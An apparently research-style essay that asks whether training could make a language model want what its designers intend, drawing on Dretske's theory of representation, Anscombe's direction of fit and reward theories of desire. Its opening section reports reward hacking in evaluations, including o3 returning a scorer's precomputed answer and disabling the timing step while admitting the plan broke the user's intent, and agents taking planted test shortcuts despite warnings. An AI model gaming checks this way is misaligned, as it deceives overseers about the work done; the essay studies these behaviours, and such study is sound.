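# Could training make a neural network want what its designers intend? Dretske's theory of content and the recruitment of a learned concept of intent

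## Understanding what people intend and wanting to do it

A language model is a neural network trained on very large amounts of human writing to produce text. Much of that writing concerns what people want, plan and mean, and current models can often correctly describe what someone intended by an instruction. But some systems describe an intention accurately and then do something else. This is a problem for AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend.

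In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports that it asked OpenAI's model o3 to write a fast kernel (a small program that runs on a graphics chip). The code o3 wrote searched the running program for the correct answer, which the scoring system had already worked out, and returned it. The code also disabled the step that let the scorer measure the real running time, so the kernel seemed to finish almost instantly. After one of several such plans, METR asked o3 ten times whether the plan adhered to the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" each time.

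Researchers call this behaviour reward hacking or specification gaming, meaning that the system gets a high score in a way nobody wanted. Ignorance could explain older examples. METR points out that the AI that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners had no general knowledge of what the objects in the game stood for or how people meant it to be played. Such ignorance can't explain o3's ten answers. Stating the intention didn't help much either. On a task called Optimize LLM Foundry, METR added instructions either to solve the problem in the intended way or not to cheat, and o3 still planned to cheat in a majority of runs.

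This case is clearer than most. On some other tasks, o3 reliably answered that its hack was what the user wanted. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, an analysis of cybersecurity tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that every model tested attempted to cheat some of the time. When asked, models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, though some may have misunderstood the rules. AISI also saw models raise the question of cheating in their written reasoning and then cheat anyway.

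Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026), in *BAITBENCH*, gave seven AI agents small prediction problems, each with a planted shortcut that raised the visible test score but failed on hidden data. When the prompt explicitly warned against such shortcuts, 54.0% of runs still counted as reward hacking, compared with 60.2% without the warning. Six of the seven agents showed awareness in at least 88% of the runs that both judges had marked as hacks. But this awareness could mean noticing the shortcut without recognizing that nobody wanted it taken. DeepSeek V4 Pro presented the shortcut as a successful strategy in 77.9% of its hacking runs and questioned its validity in 1.1%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 questioned it in 34.7%.

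Newer models still have this problem. METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had evaluated with the same software setup.

So something inside a model can yield the right answer about what people intend without controlling what the model does. Could later training make it control the model's behavior? If so, would the network *want* what its designers intend, or would it only behave as though it did in the situations that training covered?

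### What training changes

A neural network is a long series of simple arithmetic operations. Its weights are numbers that set how strongly each part of the network affects later parts, and a large model has many billions of them. When the network processes text, each layer turns one list of numbers into another, roughly by the rule $h = \sigma(Wx + b)$, where $x$ is the incoming list, $W$ and $b$ hold the weights, and $\sigma$ is a simple non-linear function. The list $h$ is called an activation pattern. While people use the model, the activations change with every word but the weights normally stay fixed.

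An internal state here is an activation pattern or part of one. Researchers often find that a particular direction in activation space correlates with a recognisable property of the input, and they call such a direction a feature. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) describes how early layers in image classifiers may respond to edges and later layers to parts of objects. A feature that correlated with "the user wants this file deleted" would be the same sort of thing, but much more abstract.

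Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, adjusts the weights so that the network predicts text. For each passage the training program computes

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights and $p_\theta$ is the probability that the network gave to the piece of text $x_t$ that really came next. It then nudges every weight in the direction that lowers $L$. Nobody tells the network to learn about intentions. But if a character in a story asks for something to stop the door banging, the next line depends on what she is trying to achieve (a wedge will do, a louder radio probably won't), and a network that tracks her purpose will predict it better. That is a reason to expect a state that tracks intent, and it is some way short of proof that one exists.

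Post-training comes afterwards. In supervised fine-tuning, developers apply the same prediction rule to a smaller set of example responses that they would like the model to imitate. In reinforcement learning the model produces its own responses, a scorer assigns each a number called the reward, and the update makes high-scoring responses more probable. In the simplest version the weights move along

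$$\mathbb{E}\big[R(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big],$$

where $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability of response $y$ to prompt $x$ and $R(y)$ is its reward. The scorer may be a person, another model that imitates people's ratings, or a program that runs tests. The reward enters only as a multiplier on the change to the weights. Nothing in the formula requires the network to represent the reward, still less to want it.

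Reinforcement learning can change how a model responds to an opportunity to cheat. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) compared four pairs of openly available models. In each pair, developers had made the later model by training the earlier one to reason. The later model gamed its task more often in every pair, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. The average rise was 301% in coding settings and 43% elsewhere, which is consistent with much of this training using coding problems. Part of the rise may reflect greater ability rather than greater inclination, since some of the earlier models could not get far enough in the harder settings to cheat.

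In a related guess about o3, METR suggests that its test tasks probably look more like the environments where developers train models to get high scores than those where they train models to follow instructions. If so, the two kinds of training put different things in control of o3's behavior in different situations.

### Content, belief and desire

The claim that a state tracks intent is a claim about its content, meaning what the state is about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) discusses why the thought that blossoms are forming is about blossoms, rather than about sunshine or nothing at all. A state's content determines when it succeeds or fails. A belief that today is sunny is true if today is sunny, and a desire for chocolate is satisfied if chocolate arrives.

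A state with content can also be wrong. In the encyclopedia's example, Joan sees a small fox and believes that there is a cat. If a belief were about whatever causes it, Joan's belief would be about cats or small foxes, so it would be true, and she could never be mistaken. The same problem arises for networks. Suppose an exasperated user types "just delete everything" without meaning it, and the network's feature for a user wanting files deleted becomes active. We can call this an error about what the user wants only if the feature is about the user's wishes and not about particular wording.

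Landau and Keren criticize the loose use of "representation" in machine learning, where it usually means just an internal encoding that a model can use. They argue that correlation cannot determine what an internal state represents, because any such state correlates with many things at once. They also cite a mathematical result by Gröger and colleagues that the number of possible spurious correlations between activations and a target property grows as models get larger. Finding a feature that correlates with intent is therefore a weak result until somebody shows what the feature does. The philosopher Fred Dretske proposed that a state represents what it has the *function* of indicating, and that learning can give it such a function.

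A belief and a desire can have the same content, so content alone doesn't distinguish them. In *Intention* (1957), Elizabeth Anscombe describes a man who goes round a shop with a list while a detective follows and writes down everything he takes. The two lists may match word for word. But if the detective's list differs from what is in the basket, he should correct the list, whereas if the shopper's list differs, he should change what is in the basket. Philosophers call this a difference in direction of fit, because beliefs are supposed to fit the world, while desires are supposed to get the world to fit them.

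o3's answers resemble the detective's list because they correctly recorded that the plan differed from what the user intended. A state with the shopper's direction of fit would have pushed o3 towards a different plan.

An intent-aligned goal, meaning a goal that the designers' intentions be fulfilled, does not determine any particular action on its own. It has to combine with beliefs about what the designers intend, for instance that they want a kernel that really is fast, and the behaviour has to change when those beliefs change. The network's concept of intent would therefore have to keep helping to form beliefs about what people want while also being part of a desire that those wants be met. Training that made the concept more influential but less accurate, by distorting it to fit whatever the network already did, would give it the second role while making it worse at the first.

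### Where the wanting would be

Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025) observe in *Goals and the Structure of Experience* that computational models of purposeful behaviour usually separate a description of the world from a reward function, which evaluates states of the world. In their own framework, the two emerge together from experience. A language model has no built-in division between the two. The reward function belongs to the training setup, and training produces a single set of weights. Every stage of training could have altered all of these weights.

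A network might still develop its own division between goals and knowledge. Carlsmith's *“Clean” vs. “messy” goal-directedness* describes a picture that many discussions of AI risk assume, in which a "goal slot" holds the objective and a separate engine of world knowledge and reasoning works out how to reach it. If a network were built like that, its understanding of what people intend would be in the engine, and post-training would only need to put a reference to that understanding in the slot to make the network want to do what they intend.

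Carlsmith contrasts this with messy systems, whose apparent goals arise from a tangle of heuristics, impulses and desires that different situations activate. He suspects that humans fall somewhere in between. He imagines a compassionate animal-rights advocate who takes a job on a factory farm to earn money for animal charities. The advocate would probably do the work worse than someone who enjoyed it, because his compassion affects how he handles the animals as well as his goals. What such a system understands is not cleanly separated from what it cares about.

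AI Optimists' *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* takes a stronger view, goal reductionism, on which talk of goals is a way of classifying patterns of behaviour and there is no further fact about what an AI is really after. The essay argues that training is unlikely to build a goal slot, because the fully general engine it requires must keep information that is useless for the task at hand. It adds that even an explicit internal objective may not describe what a system does. In its example, a hospital planner generates many surgical plans and picks the one that a classifier rates least likely to end in a lawsuit. A harder search might yield a plan to clean the operating room constantly and never operate, rather than a cunning scheme to prevent lawsuits.

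The case against slots is persuasive, but an internal state could still function as a desire without one. Thirst explains why people get up for water, even though nobody has found a slot for it in a person.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) reports an experiment on the same side. Up to 1,000 small linear networks were each trained on one of two classification tasks, and another classifier then tried and failed to predict, from the raw weights alone, which task each network had learned. The paper concludes that networks do not directly encode their goals, since very different weights can serve the same goal. But these were tiny classifiers with nothing much like a desire in them, and the test examined only their static weights. A concept of intent would show up in a model's activations as it ran, and in how its behaviour changed when an experimenter altered those activations.

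It is more useful to look at what goals do. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) identifies two properties of goals. They control rational behaviour, and they combine with one another and with new knowledge. Somebody who wants to run the Boston marathon and also to avoid injury can form the goal of running it uninjured, and will train differently after learning that they have a weak knee. A habit of running every morning lacks this flexibility. In principle, an experimenter could test a network for these properties even if it had no goal slot. Reading a network's goals directly from its internals is much harder. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) challenges researchers to build a "thought logging" system, which would list an AI's beliefs, desires and similar attitudes over time, and notes that even for humans we have only piecemeal versions.

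### The hypothesis in three steps

The proposal that a network could come to want what its designers intend breaks up into three claims:

1. An intent concept exists. Pretraining leaves the network with an internal state that tracks what its designers intend, whether or not that state guides action. Correct answers like o3's are some evidence for this. They could also come from a shallow association between descriptions of cheating and the word "no", so the better evidence would be a single state at work across many tasks and wordings.

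2. Post-training recruits the concept because it indicates intent. An indicator is a state that reliably occurs when some condition holds, and recruitment is the process by which learning gives an indicator control over behaviour because of what it indicates. "Because" is the demanding word. If the responses that designers intended were also, throughout training, the responses that scored well, the state that gained control may have gained it as a sign of a high score.

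3. The recruited state then has the role of a desire. It combines with new beliefs to select new means, and it counts as satisfied only when the designers' intentions have in fact been fulfilled, however things look to a rater. A network could pass the test of recruitment and fail this one, if all it had acquired was a firm habit of doing as people intend in familiar settings.

This report joins claims that were made separately. The idea of recruitment comes from Dretske, who died in 2013 and did not write about large language models. METR's researchers describe o3 as seeming "misaligned with the user's goals" but take no position on what would give one of its internal states the content of a desire.

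## How an internal state comes to represent something, on Dretske's account

Dretske's *Explaining Behavior* (1988) starts from the worry that if biology can explain a person's movements, the person's beliefs may have nothing left to explain. *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation* (Lockery and Stich, 1989) illustrates this with a man called Fred, who walks to the kitchen because he wants a drink and believes he can get one there. But his legs also move because his nervous system sends electrical signals to his muscles, and biologists could in principle describe every step of that process without mentioning drinks.

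Showing that beliefs are physical states that cause movements wouldn't be enough to show that their content matters. Rupert, in *Representation and Mental Representation*, describes an opera singer whose voice breaks a glass. The words she sings have a meaning, but the glass would break just the same if they meant something else. A state in a brain or a network could likewise have content that makes no difference to what it causes. Dretske proposed that content matters earlier, by helping to explain how the state came to cause the movement.

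### Indication, function and representation

Dretske builds representation out of a simpler relation, indication. In the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, a state $C$ indicates a condition $F$ when $F$ in fact holds and

$$P(F \mid C) = 1,$$

given certain background conditions. A wide fifth ring in a tree trunk indicates that the tree grew vigorously in its fifth year. If the tree stood in dry country, the ring may also indicate heavy rain that year, since one state can indicate many conditions at once. *Explaining Behavior* was not explicit about the probability. Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, notes that Dretske made it clear in his "Reply to Reviewers" (1990) that he meant certainty.

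A state can indicate a condition without occurring every time the condition holds. A smoke alarm that never sounds without smoke indicates smoke, even if it sometimes fails to sound when there is smoke. Indication also depends on background conditions staying the same. The curve of the metal strip in a thermostat indicates the room's temperature only as long as nobody bends the strip with pliers.

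By this definition an indicator can't be wrong, because if $F$ doesn't hold then $C$ doesn't indicate it. Beliefs can be wrong, so Dretske needed something more, and he found it in the idea of a function. A damaged pineal gland still has the function of secreting the hormone melatonin when it can no longer do so. In the same way, a state with the function of indicating $F$ can occur when $F$ is absent, and then it misrepresents. An engineer gives the thermostat's strip its function by wiring it to the heater because of what its curve indicates. In an animal, learning has to do this job. Put compactly, and following Ludwig's formulation closely, the theory is:

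> $C$ represents $F$ if and only if learning recruited $C$ to cause some output because $C$ indicated $F$.

Rupert's example of a farmer who sometimes mistakes horses for cows shows how this account leaves room for error. The state in her head that we would like to call "cow" occurs when there is a cow or a horse, so strictly it indicates *cow or horse*. But she has learned to fetch a milking stool when the state occurs, and she learned this because cows were there when fetching the stool was useful. The state thereby acquires the function of indicating cows alone, so she makes a mistake when a horse triggers it.

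The example doesn't quite fit the theory, which requires that the state indicated cows. By the strict definition it never did, because the probability of a cow given the state was below one. A defender could suppose that the farmer learned on a farm without horses, where the state did guarantee a cow, and began to make mistakes only when she moved. Or the defender could accept a strong correlation instead of certainty, as Lockery and Stich do when they restate the theory. Butlin (2022) also uses correlation in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*.

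Only the weaker version is likely to fit a language model, since a feature is unlikely to match something as subtle as an intention perfectly. But the weaker version brings back Landau and Keren's problem that a state correlates with many things at once. Lockery and Stich doubt that appealing to function can settle which of those things learning picked out.

### Triggering and structuring causes

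Dretske still had to show that content helps to explain behaviour, so he distinguished two sorts of cause. Suppose a thermostat turns on the heater when the temperature drops below 68 degrees Fahrenheit. The drop is the triggering cause, which sets the process off, but it doesn't explain why the thermostat turns on the heater rather than the washing machine. The explanation is how someone wired the thermostat, and that person's work is the structuring cause.

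Lockery and Stich give a stranger example, in which a friend's garage door opens by itself as the day gets warmer. A visitor could trace every step from the bending of the thermostat's metal strip to the turning of the motor and still wonder why anyone would connect a thermostat to a garage door. Perhaps the friend did it to let the dog out in warm weather.

Dretske took behaviour to be a process in which an internal state $C$ causes a movement $M$. The rising of a woman's arm is only a movement, and it could also happen because somebody else lifted the arm. Her raising it is the whole process. On Dretske's view, asking for her reasons means asking why $C$ causes $M$ in her, and he called what explains this a structuring cause. He located the explanation in what $C$ indicated while she was learning.

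The same distinction applies to a language model. A user's prompt triggers a response, while training is the structuring cause, because it shaped the network so that this prompt leads to that response.

### Recruitment in a bird and in a network

Butlin illustrates recruitment with a bird that learns to eat red pellets. Its visual system enters a certain state when red pellets are in view, but at first this state has no special connection with pecking. While exploring, the bird happens to peck at some pellets and finds them palatable. This reward builds a connection between the visual state and pecking. If the state had occurred at random, pecking during it would have brought no more food than pecking at other times, and the connection would not have formed. So the state causes pecking partly because it occurred when red pellets were present, and on Dretske's theory it has become a simple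 belief that red pellets are there.

Learning of this kind can work by strengthening an existing connection. Lockery and Stich describe experiments on *Aplysia*, a sea slug that withdraws its gill when something touches its siphon, a fleshy spout. Experimenters shocked the animal's tail while one of the siphon's touch-sensitive neurons was active. Afterwards that neuron produced a stronger withdrawal, while another neuron, whose activity had not coincided with shocks, did not. The first neuron already had a connection to the gill, and training strengthened it. Lockery and Stich argue that this strengthening is enough for Dretske's account, so long as what the neuron indicates explains why its connection grew stronger and another's didn't. This makes the theory easier to apply to neural networks, where training mostly adjusts the strength of connections that exist from the start.

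Butlin breaks the theory down into three conditions for an output to count as an action:

1. Internal states of some type $R$ correlate with a feature of the environment $E$.
2. The system learns to produce outputs of type $B$ when it is in an $R$-state.
3. This learning happens partly because $R$-states correlate with $E$.

He then points out that AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier that assigns pictures to 1,000 categories, seems to meet all of them. Training adjusts AlexNet's weights to make the correct label for each picture more likely, and some pattern of activation comes to correlate with pictures of pandas. Weights that lead from this pattern to the answer "panda" tend to survive further training because the pattern correlates with pandas. In his own theory, which builds on Dretske's, Rupert also lists backpropagation (the method that works out how much each weight contributed to an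 error) among the processes that can help turn an indicator into a mental representation.

Butlin counts AlexNet as evidence against Dretske, whose conditions were supposed to pick out agents. AlexNet meets them, but it pursues no goal and few people would call it an agent. This objection to Dretske's account of agency seems right, but his conditions give a quite reasonable result as an account of content. If anything in AlexNet is about pandas, it is the pattern of activity that pictures of pandas normally set off, and when a picture of a badger sets it off, the network has made an error. A network can therefore meet all of Butlin's conditions without wanting anything.

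If we apply these conditions to a language model's concept of intent, they become:

1. Some activation pattern in the network correlates with the designers' intending a particular thing.
2. Post-training makes the network produce responses that fit this intention when the pattern is active.
3. Post-training has this effect partly because the pattern correlates with what the designers intend.

An experimenter could study the finished network to find out whether the pattern correlates with intent and whether it affects responses. Whether it affects them *because* of that correlation depends on the network's history. One test is whether post-training would have strengthened the pattern's influence just as much if the pattern had stopped tracking the designers' intentions but still tracked what raters liked. If so, training did not recruit the pattern because of its correlation with intent.

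Pretraining is also a kind of learning. If tracking characters' purposes helped the network predict text, then pretraining had already recruited the pattern. On Dretske's theory, the pattern would then represent intentions before post-training began. But at that stage it would represent the intentions of whoever the text was about, and it would control only the network's predictions.

### Whether content does any explaining

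Ludwig accepts that we can define representation as Dretske does, but denies that representation, so defined, can explain behaviour. His main reason is that the function comes too late. The bird's visual state gets the function of indicating red pellets only when learning has recruited it to cause pecking, so the function can't be why it came to cause pecking. It came to do so because it *had indicated* red pellets beforehand, and mere indication is not yet content.

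He also presents the problem as a piece of logic. Let $A$ stand for "$C$ causes $M$", $B$ for "$C$ causes some output", and $D$ for "$C$ indicated $F$". Dretske wants to say that $A$ is true because $C$ represents $F$. Putting in his definition of representation gives

$$A \text{ because } (B \text{ because } D).$$

But whatever explains why $C$ causes this particular movement also explains why it causes some output, so it follows that

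$$B \text{ because } (B \text{ because } D).$$

Ludwig calls this nonsense because it explains $B$ by the fact that $B$ has an explanation, when the real explanation is $D$. Dretske can't avoid the problem by defining representation as past indication, because nearly everything that has existed for a while has indicated something and would therefore be a representation.

Ludwig presented an earlier version of the paper at a conference in 1991, and he reports that Dretske replied there that content is relevant as a pointer. On this view, citing what a state represents directs attention to the past indication that was causally responsible. Ludwig finds this implausible and asks why we don't just cite the past indication. He would prefer to explain reasons by their systematic dependence on the nervous system. Similarly, a desk's solidity depends on the forces in its microstructure, but it still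 explains why a computer doesn't sink through the desk.

Ludwig seems right that a pointer is not a cause, but a pointer is enough if we only want to say what a trained network's states are about. By the time we ask what AlexNet's panda pattern represents, training is over, so it doesn't matter that the pattern acquired its content after the wiring. The objection does restrict what we can say about an intent concept. We could say that post-training gave the concept control because it tracked what the designers intended, but not that post-training did so because the concept meant "what the designers intend".

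Hofmann and Schulte, later critics whom Butlin cites, argue that Dretske's theory would have to divide meanings so finely that the result is deeply counterintuitive, and that even these meanings would not be the structuring causes of behaviour. They consider facts about information better candidates, but conclude that the real structuring causes are facts of co-instantiation, meaning that the state and the condition actually occurred together. On this view, the bird came to peck because its visual state and some red pellets were present on the same occasions. It made no further difference whether any reliable connection explained those coincidences.

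This objection applies directly to neural networks. A training program computes each update from the examples it is given. If two networks start with the same weights and train on the same examples in the same order, with the same random choices, they will end up the same, even if a feature matched the designers' intentions for a good reason in one case and by a fluke of sampling in the other. Someone who wants to assign content to a trained network can't set this objection aside as easily as Ludwig's point about timing. The obvious repair is to say that learning recruited the state because it *occurred together with* $F$, but then a lucky run of examples could make a state represent something it had never reliably indicated.

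### A belief with no fixed output

Dretske's theory ties a belief to the output that learning recruited it to cause, and Ludwig objects that most beliefs have no such output. A man who believes that you have insulted him may do nothing if he is timid, hit you if he has a temper, or quietly plan to embarrass you in public. Next week the same belief may lead him to do something else, because his other beliefs and desires have changed. If learning gave the belief its content by connecting it with one kind of movement, that content is irrelevant to explaining the others.

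The natural repair is to say that learning recruits a state for a *role*, in which the state's effects depend on what other states are present. Ludwig doubts that this can work. A reward reaches the learner as an immediate stimulus, such as a taste, and he can't see how a process sensitive only to such stimuli could select a role that depends on which distant condition a state indicates. *Content, intention, and explanation* raises a related problem about extended sequences of behaviour. Even if Dretske can account for each part of a sequence separately, the parts may make sense only as contributions to a goal.

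Dretske's original version suits AlexNet's panda pattern well, because the pattern has only one function. But an intent concept that serves a goal has to combine with changing beliefs about what people want. Even if we leave aside the question of what explains what, connecting the concept to a fixed set of responses would not be enough.

Neural networks have an advantage over the simple learner that Ludwig had in mind. An activation pattern feeds into many later computations, and an update can change how its effect depends on other patterns active at the same time. Training can therefore shape the pattern's role in the network as well as a single connection. But Ludwig's question about distant conditions remains. Unless the reward varied with the designers' intentions across the examples, it cannot favour a role that depends on those intentions.

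### Agents without a history

Ludwig also thinks Dretske makes too much of the past. If we discovered that someone had come into existence exactly five minutes ago, we would still readily explain his behaviour by his reasons, and so would he. On Dretske's account we would be wrong to do so, because learning would not have recruited his internal states. Ludwig adds that the example could use thirty years if five minutes seems too short.

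*Swampman, Etiology, and Content* discusses a well-known related case. Swampman is physically just like an ordinary person but has no past, and many philosophers are sure that his thoughts are about things. Defenders of history-based theories tend to answer that two physical duplicates can differ in what their thoughts refer to. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, they usually add that being able to recognise beliefs doesn't make us experts on what beliefs fundamentally are, just as recognising water didn't tell anyone what water is made of. This is a fair answer to an appeal to intuition, but it gives no positive reason to believe that history is necessary.

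A trained network has a history of learning, so it meets Dretske's requirement whether or not the requirement is justified. Copies of the network presumably inherit their content from the original, since its training explains why they have the weights they do. The requirement causes trouble only in odd cases, such as a random process producing an identical file of weights. Dretske would have to say that the resulting network's states represented nothing, even though it would behave exactly like the trained one. Because their behavior would be the same, anyone worried about what the two networks might do should worry equally about both.

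Dennett (1994), in *The Practical Requirements for Making a Conscious Robot*, uses "origin chauvinism" for the belief that a thing's origin alone could make some mysterious difference to its worth or nature. He was writing about consciousness rather than content. He still thought it quite plausible that a long infancy of learning might be the only practical way to design everything a conscious robot needs. A network's history is also useful evidence, even if it is not essential to content, because knowing which examples shaped a state helps us guess what it will do on new ones.

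### Why it has to be learning

Evolution and engineers connect internal states with useful outputs, just as learning does. According to Butlin, this led Dennett (1991), in *Ways of Establishing Harmony*, to ask why only learning should count.

Butlin gives a partial answer on Dretske's behalf, which is that without the learning requirement, thermostats and plants would be agents. One of Dretske's examples is the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer. Some state inside it must correlate with the season and cause the change, but it would be odd to say that thought governs the colour of its petals. Butlin admits that this reply is unsatisfying. I agree, because it relies on the answer we would like without explaining why learning provides it. He suggests that an agent might also need some independence from its designers' knowledge, or from whatever information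 went into its initial form. He then grants Dretske the point.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dretske held in 1986 that a creature could represent something determinate only if it could learn new ways of detecting that thing. By 1988 he appears to have dropped this as a general requirement, but he still thought learning was necessary for the kind of content that can explain behaviour. So a critic who only wants to say what a state represents might not need the learning requirement.

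Dretske had a further argument, at least against design. Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Robot Intentionality III*, a page of course notes, quotes an essay in which he compares a theory of the mind to a recipe. A recipe for candy can't list candy as an ingredient, and for the same reason a recipe for thought can't include anybody's thoughts. A thermostat's strip has its function because an engineer understood what the strip indicated, so the engineer's thoughts are among the ingredients.

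A neural network probably doesn't have the same defect, even though its developers choose the training data and the rewards with a purpose in mind. Lockery and Stich discuss a rat in a box where pressing a lever brings food, but only when a light is on. An experimenter decided all of this in advance. For Dretske, the rat's internal state still represents the light, because the rat's own learning connected that state with the lever. A trained network is more like the rat than the thermostat, because its developers decide what to reward, but normally nobody chooses which internal pattern will come to control the output.

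Butlin reports that Dretske (1993), in *Can intelligence be artificial?*, denied that genuine artificial intelligence was possible, because intelligence has to be a product of learning and nothing artificial can be a product of learning. Butlin finds this surprising, because *Explaining Behavior* had mentioned learning in connectionist systems, the term then used for neural networks. The denial makes sense for a machine whose builders install its states ready-made, but not for a network that people built and then trained to set its weights.

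*Comments on can intelligence be artificial? (1993)*, a published response to Dretske, leaves more room for ready-made states. It distinguishes a system acquiring a representational state from an existing state becoming representational. Engineers might therefore load a machine with states "destined" to acquire particular contents once it began to interact with its environment. A pretrained network is in a somewhat similar position at the start of post-training. It may already have a pattern that tracks what people intend, which later learning could connect to new outputs. But "destined" would be too strong here, because post-training could just as well recruit some other pattern that happened to predict the reward.

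## What would make a recruited state a desire

Dretske's theory explains how learning turns an indicator into a belief, but a belief alone doesn't lead to action. The bird that believes there are red pellets in front of it pecks only because it also wants something. Dretske gave a separate account of wanting, which Ludwig summarises. Suppose a movement $M$ leads to a stimulus $R$ when the indicator $C$ is present, and the animal therefore tends to build a link from $C$ to $M$. Dretske identifies this tendency with a "pure desire" for $R$.

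The bird's belief is about red pellets because that is what $C$ indicated. The content of its desire depends instead on the reinforcer, which is the outcome that makes the behaviour leading to it more likely in future. Here the reinforcer was probably a pleasant taste.

The hypothesis about networks is therefore incomplete. If post-training recruits a network's intent concept because the concept tracks what the designers intend, then on Dretske's account the network has a belief about what they intend. That belief serves a desire for whatever reinforced the network's behaviour, such as a high score. Similarly, a waiter who cares only about tips may know exactly what his customers want, and be guided by this knowledge in nearly everything he does at work, without wanting them to enjoy their meal.

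The desire may not belong to the network alone. In reinforcement learning, the training program strengthens whatever led to a high reward, so the tendency to build links belongs to the network and the program together. Once developers freeze the weights and release the model, nothing builds links any more, so the released model would have beliefs but no pure desires. Animals go on learning, so this problem hardly arises for them.

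Philosophers soon raised other doubts. A 1990 symposium on Dretske's book included "Dretske's Desires" and Dennis Stampe's "Desires as Reasons". Ludwig cites Stampe when he questions whether the account explains how reasons *rationalise* an action, or show what the agent saw in it. If a woman opens a window because she wants fresh air, her desire shows what attracted her to opening it. The fact that fresh air tends to strengthen her window-opening doesn't obviously show what she saw in it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), Stampe's own theory is that to desire something is for it to appear good.

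Papineau (1993), in *Philosophical Naturalism*, objects that people often satisfy a desire without reinforcing what they did to satisfy it. He has often satisfied his desire for chocolate by going to the corner shop, but he still has no desire to visit the shop for its own sake. He doesn't need one, because he knows that the shop sells chocolate. Papineau regards reinforcement as a relatively primitive way of producing actions, which an animal needs if it can't work out what leads to what. This is a good objection to any theory on which every desire is for whatever reinforces behaviour. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dretske never offered a complete theory of desire. He held only that desires determine what will drive learning by reinforcement.

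### Fulfilled intent as the reinforcer

The simplest way to make the network want what its designers intend would be to make the fulfilment of their intentions the reinforcer, $R$. A pure desire for $R$ would then be a desire for exactly what they intend.

An outcome can reinforce behaviour only by affecting the learning process, and the training program receives just a number. If the developers want a fast kernel, that number is a reward that depends on a timer's reading. Someone could reply that food reinforces a rat's lever-pressing, although it affects the rat only through its senses. If the reward was always high because the kernel was fast, perhaps the fast kernel was the reinforcer in the same sense.

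The fast kernel, the timer's reading and the number all belong to one causal chain, and Dretske's definition gives no rule for choosing which of them the desire is for. The number seems to be the best candidate, because the program would have made exactly the same changes to the weights if the scorer had returned the same numbers for a worse reason.

Supervised fine-tuning has no reinforcer of this kind, because the program compares the network's output with an example, regardless of what the output leads to. So this proposal works only for reinforcement learning, and only on a generous reading of "reinforcer". Even then, the desire would end when the developers froze the weights.

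### Intent as what drives learning

Timothy Schroeder developed Dretske's idea into a full theory. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's formulation, an organism desires $p$ if it uses representations of $p$ to drive reward-based learning. This helps explain how a desire could be for something distant or abstract, because a brain can represent things it can't sense directly.

Pober (2024), in *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*, discusses a later version by Arpaly and Schroeder, on which to desire something is to constitute it as a reward. Their example is Juan, an inexperienced dancer who steps back as his partner approaches and then sees his partner smile. The brain's reward system compares the reward it received with the reward it expected:

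$$\delta = r_{\text{received}} - r_{\text{expected}}.$$

If $\delta$ is positive, Juan becomes more likely to make the same step in future. On this theory he then wants his partner to smile, plausibly because he wants approval.

The reward theory gives a plausible result for Radioman, a character in an argument by Warren Quinn. Radioman turns on every radio he comes across, but he gets no pleasure from it and can't give any reason for it. He is disposed to turn on radios but apparently has no desire to, and on the reward theory a disposition isn't enough for a desire. The theory also implies that a creature that could never move or feel could still have desires, as long as it could represent and learn in the right way. The encyclopedia grants that this is likely to seem outlandish.

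Schroeder's definition at least leaves room for a network to have desires. In ordinary reinforcement learning a language model wouldn't qualify, because a separate scorer supplies the reward. It might qualify if it graded its own outputs during training. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, note that developers sometimes get ratings from AI systems instead of people. Suppose the network being trained is also the rater, and it rates a response highly when it represents the response as doing what the designers intended. Its own representation that their intent was fulfilled would then drive its learning, as the definition requires.

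If the rater is an earlier copy with fixed weights, one network's representation drives another's learning, and it's unclear whether either has the desire. The rating must also depend on whether the response fulfils the intention, not on something easier to detect, such as a confident tone.

Freezing the weights creates a further problem. Reward theorists distinguish standing desires, which people have even when they are asleep, from occurrent desires, which move them to act at a particular time. Pober compares a standing desire to a light bulb that a switch can turn on. A frozen network may still have the circuits that graded its outputs, but they no longer cause learning. Freezing is more like disconnecting the bulb than switching it off, so on a strict reading the network no longer has even the standing desire.

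Perhaps learning doesn't need to change the weights. Goldstein and Levinstein note that language models also learn from the text in their prompts, and they cite a finding that GPT-2 improved with more examples much as an ideal statistical reasoner would. If a model with fixed weights tries something, judges that it isn't what the user wanted and changes its approach, it is arguably using a representation of fulfilled intent to drive learning. But Goldstein and Levinstein treat learning from the prompt as a way of revising beliefs, and the model doesn't keep what it learned for the next conversation. At best, this only distantly resembles the learning Schroeder had in mind, which changes how much reward value an animal attaches to things.

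Pober thinks that desire depends on expected reward, whereas Arpaly and Schroeder tie it to received reward. Marge expects to hate frog legs, tries them so as not to upset her host, and loves them. Homer's mouth waters at a chocolate bar that he loved as a child, but when he bites into it he finds it far too sweet. If desires depend on received reward, Marge wanted frog legs (or something that tastes like them) all along, and Homer didn't want the chocolate bar. Pober finds it more natural to say that Homer wanted the chocolate bar and Marge didn't want frog legs. On his theory, to desire something is to expect, by way of the reward system, that it will be rewarding.

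His main argument is that a desire has to come before the action it causes, whereas received reward comes afterwards. He describes an experiment in which monkeys got apple juice if they pressed the left of two levers when a light blinked. At first, their reward systems produced a learning signal when the juice arrived. Once they had learned the task, the signal came when the light blinked. Expected reward therefore rises early enough to cause the lever press.

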